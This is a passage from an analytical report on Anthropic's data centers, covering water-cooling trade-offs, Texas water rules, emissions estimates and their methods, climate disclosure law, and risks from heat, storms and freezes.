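The promise is hard to test because Anthropic didn't define "water-efficient", set a limit in liters per kilowatt-hour or give a date. Both an evaporative system that recycles its water well and a chiller that evaporates none could count as efficient. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have published water figures for any site. Google, by comparison, has promised to disclose its data centers' annual water use.

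Anthropic's cooling promise could also conflict with its promise, in the same announcement, to cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks. If it saves water by using chillers, they will use the most power on the same afternoons that demand peaks. Anthropic could keep both promises by installing batteries or by pausing some of its computing, which would reduce revenue. If it published an estimate of one campus's water and power use on a peak day, outsiders could see which approach it had chosen.

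### Water rules in Texas

Texas treats surface water and groundwater very differently. Rivers and lakes belong to the state, and anyone taking a large amount needs a water right from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the same agency that issues air permits. In a drought, holders of older rights get their water first. A data center with a new right would be among the last to get water, so most developers buy from a city or river authority that already holds older rights. These suppliers' drought plans restrict use in stages, and an industrial customer can lose part of its supply in a dry summer.

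In Texas, groundwater belongs to the landowner, who can pump it fairly freely unless the land lies in a groundwater conservation district. These local districts can require permits for large wells, limit pumping, and tighten the limits if the aquifer drops too quickly. The Texas campuses linked to Anthropic whose locations are public are all in such districts: Hubbard in Prairielands, Rockdale in Post Oak Savannah, and Cedar Creek in Lost Pines. Texas counties can rarely stop a data center, so a well permit may be one of opponents' few local chances to object.

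Governor Abbott's voluntary guidelines call for operators to reuse their water. A cooling tower can reuse water several times before draining it, but it cannot reuse water that has evaporated. Senate Bill 6 deals with electricity and does not limit water use.

A one-gigawatt campus that relied on evaporation would consume about 11 million gallons of water a day at the rate in the worked example. A district might well refuse to permit that much pumping, and a small town could not supply it. With chillers, the campus would need up to 150 MW more power. At the roughly $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly paid for its gas generators, the additional generators would cost about $300 million, plus fuel. The campus would bring in that much revenue in a little over a week, so a developer in central Texas has good reason to order chillers rather than wait for a well permit.

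## Emissions from Anthropic's contracted power and exposure to extreme weather

A data center that switches to chillers saves water but needs more power, and much of Anthropic's new power will come from gas. The company hasn't published its greenhouse gas emissions. The most detailed outside estimate is Better Data Center Project's November case study, which put Anthropic's emissions from power use at 17 million to 38 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2028, with a middle case of 32 million. (A tonne is a metric ton, about 10% heavier than a US ton. CO2 equivalent counts other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

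The project, an advocacy group that has criticized the rush to build gas plants for data centers, released the study three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It also published its data for each site, so readers can check the total.

### How the project made its estimate

The project started from the 15 GW of computing capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026. It traced 5.9 to 9.6 GW of this to specific data centers, then worked out which power plants would supply each one.

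The power source is easy to identify for a campus with its own gas plant. For a campus on the public grid, the project looked for the marginal generators, the plants that raise their output when demand rises. By this method, gas would supply 87% of Anthropic's power in 2028 and coal 11%. Coal would produce nearly a quarter of the emissions, because a coal plant emits about one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, more than twice as much as a typical gas plant.

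About 2 GW of the 2.5 GW of on-site gas would come from inefficient simple-cycle turbines and engines. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reports another deal of this type, in which Anthropic signed for 300 to 500 MW from Enchanted Rock. Enchanted Rock's units supply only 0.5 MW each, so the order would take 600 to 1,000 of them.

If these machines burn 9 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour and a combined-cycle plant burns 6.5, then 2 GW of the machines running at 80% of capacity would emit about 1.9 million more tonnes of CO2 a year than combined-cycle plants generating the same amount of electricity. The extra gas would cost about $140 million a year at $4 per MMBtu. Anthropic bears the fuel cost at some of its sites, so it has a financial reason to want more efficient machines, but combined-cycle plants take longer to build.

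A short calculation roughly reproduces the middle case:

9.6 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% use ≈ 67 million MWh a year

67 million MWh × 0.476 tonnes ≈ 32 million tonnes a year

The project calculated an average emissions rate of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour, a range that includes 0.476 tonnes (about 1,050 pounds). The rate is plausible for power that comes mostly from gas. Project Jupiter's projected emissions in New Mexico work out to nearly the same rate if its fuel cells run at full output.

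At the same emissions rate, 5.9 GW running at about 70% of capacity would produce the project's low figure of 17 million tonnes, and 9.6 GW running at 95% would produce its high figure.

### Marginal and average power

Basing the estimate on marginal generators instead of the grid's average mix raises it considerably. Suppose a grid gets 30 GW from wind, solar and nuclear plants, all at full output, and 20 GW from gas. If a new data center adds 1 GW of demand, gas plants supply all of it because the other plants can't produce more. The marginal method therefore treats the data center as running entirely on gas, while the average mix would put gas at 40% of its power.

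Both calculations are legitimate. The marginal one estimates how much the data center increases emissions, while the average one assigns it a share of the grid's existing emissions in proportion to the electricity it uses. The marginal method seems better for judging a decision to build. WattTime, a nonprofit that measures marginal emissions, says the result depends heavily on time and place. At night, a data center might cause a plant to burn coal, but at noon the same data center might use solar power that would otherwise be wasted.

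The method is less reliable for estimates several years ahead. Existing gas plants meet new demand first, but continued demand also leads companies to build new plants, and many of those in Texas are solar farms and batteries. Better Data Center Project attributed no grid renewables to Anthropic in the short term because the company had made no commitment to new renewable capacity in the United States. That assumption is reasonable for 2028 but would be less so for 2035. The project also counted another 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants under development for the grid, so new demand won't lead only to solar farms.

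Using the average American grid mix (767 pounds per megawatt-hour) for the grid-connected sites reduces the middle case from 32 million tonnes to about 26 million. The on-site gas plants would emit about 8 million tonnes of the total under either method.

As another check, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports a Harvard estimate that 403 of the largest US data centers used 82 million MWh in the year to April 2025 and produced 25.7 million tonnes of CO2. At that rate, Anthropic's 67 million MWh would produce about 21 million tonnes. The Harvard study's senior author, Francesca Dominici, said its estimate was two to three times what previous studies had shown, so these numbers can change a lot with the method used.

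### How much of the capacity will run

A data center rarely draws all the power in its contract. Developers sometimes say that AI data centers have a load factor above 90%, but load factor compares a site's average draw with its own peak draw. A site that has a contract for 100 MW, peaks at 85 MW and averages 75 MW has a load factor of 88% but uses only 75% of its contracted capacity. An emissions estimate based on contracted capacity should use the 75% figure.

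Chris Crosby, chief executive of the developer Compass Datacenters, said on a Heatmap podcast that the maximum loads developers give utilities don't match what their sites actually use. He also thought about 80% of requests for grid power could never go ahead. Many of those requests come from land speculators with no tenant, so the projects Anthropic has leased should be much more likely to go ahead. Anthropic has been so short of compute that it will probably use its chips heavily.

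Delayed openings would also reduce the total. Even without delays, sites that open in the autumn of 2028 will emit CO2 for only part of that year. If capacity grew steadily from 6 GW to 9.6 GW over the year, it would average 7.8 GW.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case alone.

| Assumption | Emissions in 2028, million tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Middle case | 32 |
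| Sites use 60% of their capacity | 24 |
| Capacity grows from 6 to 9.6 GW during the year | 26 |
| Grid power has the average US mix | 26 |
| All power has the Harvard study's emissions rate | 21 |
| All 15 GW of contracted capacity runs | 50 |

Lower use, gradual growth and the average grid mix together would give about 16 million tonnes, slightly below the project's low figure. The range therefore looks fair, though 32 million is nearer the top than the bottom. Including the largest omission, at least 5.4 GW that the project could not trace to a site, would raise the estimate. The estimate covers only power use, so it excludes emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

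These emissions cost shareholders almost nothing today because neither the federal government nor Texas, Tennessee or Kentucky taxes carbon. A tax of $50 a tonne would cost $1.6 billion a year in the middle case if power suppliers passed all of it on. That equals 9% of Anthropic's annualized compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, but would be a much smaller share of the 2028 expense.

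### Comparisons with other companies

Better Data Center Project wrote that Anthropic's 2028 emissions could exceed those of Meta, Microsoft and Google combined. It used the three companies' location-based emissions, which depend on the plants that serve the local grid and give no credit for renewable energy bought elsewhere. Meta emitted 5.9 million tonnes by this measure, Microsoft 12 million and Google 15 million, for a total of 32.9 million. The middle estimate for Anthropic is slightly below that total, so the claim holds only near the top of the range.

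The comparison is also uneven. Location-based accounts normally use a grid's average mix, but the project used marginal generators for Anthropic. Using the average mix, Anthropic's total would be about 26 million tonnes, roughly a fifth less than the three companies' total. The project also compared a forecast for 2028 with the companies' latest reported emissions, which will probably have grown by then. Some of the emissions overlap because Anthropic rents computing from Google and Microsoft.

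Still, it is remarkable that a company with $482 million of capital spending in half a year could come anywhere near the combined electricity emissions of three of the world's largest data center operators. Anthropic would also have roughly matched all the power plants in California, which emitted 31.1 million tonnes in 2024. (That figure excludes the electricity California imports.)

Anthropic accounts for a modest part of the expansion of gas power. A Bloomberg News analysis published by Fortune (2026) in August found that 99 gas plants proposed for data centers would emit about 318 million tonnes a year at typical running rates, increasing the US power industry's emissions by about 20%. In the middle case, Anthropic's power would increase them by about 2%.

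### Renewable power in Norway and Canada

Anthropic says it is "working to broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies". Better Data Center Project found only two renewable commitments, both abroad. One is a data center lease in Norway with Bitdeer, which began in bitcoin mining. The other is a campus at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, where the developer EverWind also plans to build renewable power.

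The Canadian project could do more for the climate than the Norwegian one. A data center in Norway can run on existing hydropower, which supplies nearly all of the country's electricity. But Norway exports its surplus, and its neighbors may burn more gas if a data center uses some of it. By the project's own marginal method, the Norwegian site isn't emission-free. New wind farms in Nova Scotia would add clean power, and if EverWind built enough of them, Anthropic's campus would use less power from the province's existing grid.

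According to Joshi, Anthropic urged the US government in a July 2025 policy paper to set targets for new gas generation and also encouraged more solar and nuclear power. Anthropic's February pledge to bring new generation online didn't specify a fuel, so a gas plant would satisfy it.

Anthropic could fairly respond that location-based accounting ignores its cloud providers' very large purchases of wind and solar power. These purchases have helped developers finance new wind and solar farms. But a provider can buy solar power generated at noon in one state to offset electricity that a data center uses at midnight in another, where the plant supplying that electricity may still burn gas.

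Anthropic has also joined Frontier, a coalition whose members pay companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026, *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*). Frontier began in 2022 with $925 million in pledges from its founders. At $300 a tonne, that sum would pay to remove about 3 million tonnes, or five weeks of Anthropic's emissions in the middle case.

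### Climate disclosure law in late 2026

No federal rule required Anthropic to publish its emissions when it filed its S-1. In March 2024, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule that would have made large listed companies report material emissions and some of the costs of severe weather. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect. The agency stopped defending the rule in court in 2025 and proposed rescinding it on May 29, 2026, according to Intelligize. The public comment period closed on August 3 (Duman, 2026, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*).

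Anthropic still had to disclose climate risks that were material to its business, under the same general rules that cover its other risk factors. But it could decide for itself that its emissions weren't material.

California law goes further. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It divides their emissions into three scopes, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines as follows:

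| Scope | Emissions covered | Likely example at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sources the company owns or controls | Gas generators, if Anthropic runs them itself |
| 2 | Electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys and uses | Power at data centers Anthropic controls |
| 3 | Other indirect emissions, from suppliers to customers | Power at a cloud provider's data center |

The state's detailed regulation took effect on October 12, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, eight days before Anthropic's registration became effective.

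Business groups had challenged the law as compelled speech. On November 9, a day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead but held that the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violated the First Amendment. It reached the same conclusion about SB 261, a companion law that would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. WilmerHale advised companies in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) that the ruling did not affect that year's reports.

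The decision leaves out most of what critics want to know. Under the usual accounting rules, when Anthropic rents computing from Amazon or SpaceX, emissions from the electricity count as the provider's Scope 2 and Anthropic's Scope 3. A company could cause millions of tonnes of emissions through rented computers and report almost none of them. As Anthropic moves into dedicated data centers, more of these emissions may count as its own Scope 2, depending on whether it or its partner controls the site.

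The first reports also contain old data and receive little checking. The law firm Miller Nash (2026) explained that California would not require outside assurance or a standard template in the first year. A company that uses the calendar year would report data for 2025, when Anthropic had around 1.4 GW of capacity and none of its Anthropic Direct sites had opened. Companies that weren't collecting emissions data in December 2024 could instead send a statement on company letterhead saying so, according to ISS-Corporate's *California Climate Laws Update*.

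Raimonde and Maxwell expected the law to make the new AI companies disclose, but it may not have applied to Anthropic in 2026. California's draft regulation used the lower of a company's revenues from its two previous fiscal years, and Anthropic's 2024 revenue was probably below $1 billion. If the final version kept that test, Anthropic's first report would be due in 2027. The company doesn't appear to have published a report or said whether the law applied to it.

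The maximum penalty for breaking the law is $500,000 a year, which Anthropic earned about every four minutes in the third quarter. Ignoring the law to avoid bad publicity would probably bring a company worse publicity, even if it could afford the fine.

### Criticism of Anthropic's silence

Worland criticized Anthropic in TIME for saying little about the climate effects of its gas use. Worland saw this as part of a broader pattern in which AI had taken so much of the available money and attention that climate ventures now had to attach themselves to it. Yoder reported that Greenpeace accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to help it throw "the planet into the climate furnace".

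The filing supports the complaint that it is silent on emissions. Its risk factors use the word "energy" 14 times and "climate" or "climate change" four times, according to Heatmap's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026). Word counts are a crude measure, but a filing of more than 330 pages had room for a paragraph on emissions.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no published emissions, net-zero target or sustainability report in August, Raimonde and Maxwell found. The big cloud companies publish all of these, but their emissions have still risen steeply, so disclosure doesn't guarantee that companies will limit them. Many investors have also stopped asking for this information. Ioannis Ioannou, who studies corporate sustainability at London Business School, told Raimonde and Maxwell that the AI companies "should absolutely be disclosing" because of the potential scale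 of their impact.

His argument is hard to dismiss. Anthropic must already know how much power it has contracted at each site. Publishing each site's power source and expected use would let outsiders replace the project's guesses with facts, and the emissions total might be lower than 32 million tonnes.

Countries at the COP31 climate talks in Turkey launched a voluntary pledge on November 16 for companies to power data centers with clean energy and be more open about their power use, water use and emissions. Supporters of AI often argue that it will eventually help reduce emissions, for instance by finding better battery materials. They may well be right, but Borenstein and McDermott quoted Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, as saying that claims about future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now".

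### Heat and storms

Anthropic also warned in its S-1 about the physical effects of climate change. SB 261 would have required more detail on these risks, but the courts have blocked it.

On hot days, a gas-powered campus needs more power for its chillers, while its turbines produce less because hot air is thinner. A simple turbine that produces 100 MW on a 59°F day may produce only about 85 MW at 104°F. Suppose a campus with 1 GW of computers needs 1.2 GW in total at that temperature. It would need turbines rated at about 1.4 GW, before counting spares. The extra 200 MW or so would cost about $400 million at the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly paid for its generators. Engines lose less output than turbines in ordinary summer heat, and batteries can help for a few hours in the late afternoon.

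A developer that plans for the hottest days on record could still be underprepared if summers keep getting hotter. This risk is fairly manageable because forecasters can predict heat waves and Anthropic can pause some training for an afternoon.

Storms cause longer outages. Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than 2 million homes and businesses around Houston in July 2024, mostly by bringing down local wires. Large data centers usually connect to high-voltage lines, which survive storms better, and a campus with its own plant may not need them at all. But on-site generation puts the computers, the power plant and the spare generators in one place, where a single tornado could destroy all three, though one is very unlikely to hit a particular campus in a given year.

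Insurance would normally pay the owner to rebuild, but Anthropic would lose the capacity in the meantime. At the earlier rough figure of $1.1 billion in monthly revenue per gigawatt, losing a 500 MW site for three months would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in revenue. Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported weather damage at any of its sites.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Cold is the most serious weather risk for Anthropic's gas plants in Texas because it can cut off their fuel supply and shut down their generators at the same time.

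In mid-February 2021, Arctic air covered all of Texas for several days. Demand for electric heating rose sharply just as power plants began to fail. The grid came within about five minutes of collapsing completely, and its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered utilities to cut as much as 20 GW of demand to prevent that. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. State health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

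The gas and power failures reinforced each other. Water and other liquids that come up with natural gas froze in the wells and nearby equipment, blocking the flow, and Texas gas production fell by almost half. Households also burned more gas for heat, which left less for power plants. Instruments and water pipes at the power plants froze too. When the blackouts began, utilities cut power to some wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors because nobody had registered them as essential. That reduced the gas supply further, and more power plants shut down.

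Federal investigators found that freezing equipment and fuel problems together caused about three-quarters of the unplanned outages at power plants across Texas and neighboring states. Gas plants made up more than half of the units that failed. Coal plants, wind turbines and a nuclear reactor also failed, so switching fuels alone would not have solved the problem.

Spare generators would not have helped an off-grid campus, because they would have needed gas from the same frozen wells. Planners usually assume that machines fail independently, which is not true in a freeze.

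It isn't clear that climate change makes such freezes more likely. Warming should make extreme cold rarer on average. Some scientists think changes in the Arctic can send more cold air south, but others find little evidence for this. This uncertainty hardly matters to an investor, because one freeze during a 20-year power contract would be enough to cause the damage.

### What Texas has changed since

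A 2021 Texas law requires power plants and essential gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Inspectors now visit power plants to check their insulation and heaters. Regulators have mapped the gas facilities that supply power plants so utilities know not to cut them off. ERCOT also pays some plants to keep backup fuel on site.

The grid got through severe cold in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordered blackouts, but neither storm was as long and severe as the one in 2021. Companies have since connected more than 10 GW of batteries, which can cover a short gap before sunrise. Most run out within a couple of hours, and the 2021 shortage lasted for days.

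The new rules may not protect Anthropic's most isolated sites. Texas wrote them mainly for plants that supply the public grid, so the operator of a private plant that never connects to the grid may have to set its own cold-weather standard. Anthropic or its partners could write such a standard into their contracts, though no public account of those contracts mentions one.

Storing fuel is possible but difficult at this scale. A one-gigawatt plant running at 80% of capacity for five days would need about 6.3 million gallons of diesel, or around 700 tanker trucks. At $3 a gallon, the fuel would cost $19 million, compared with more than $180 million in revenue over the five days. The tanks would cost more, diesel would pollute more than gas, and many gas engines can't burn it. A developer might sensibly store enough to run half the campus for two days and accept the rest of the risk.

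Anthropic's reported Texas campuses are close enough together for one freeze to reach all of them. If a freeze stopped the roughly 2.3 GW of planned on-site gas plants for five days, Anthropic would lose about $420 million, or 2.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Rockdale, which uses the grid, could lose power in the same emergency. Anthropic could move some customers' requests to data centers in other states, but only if those had spare chips.
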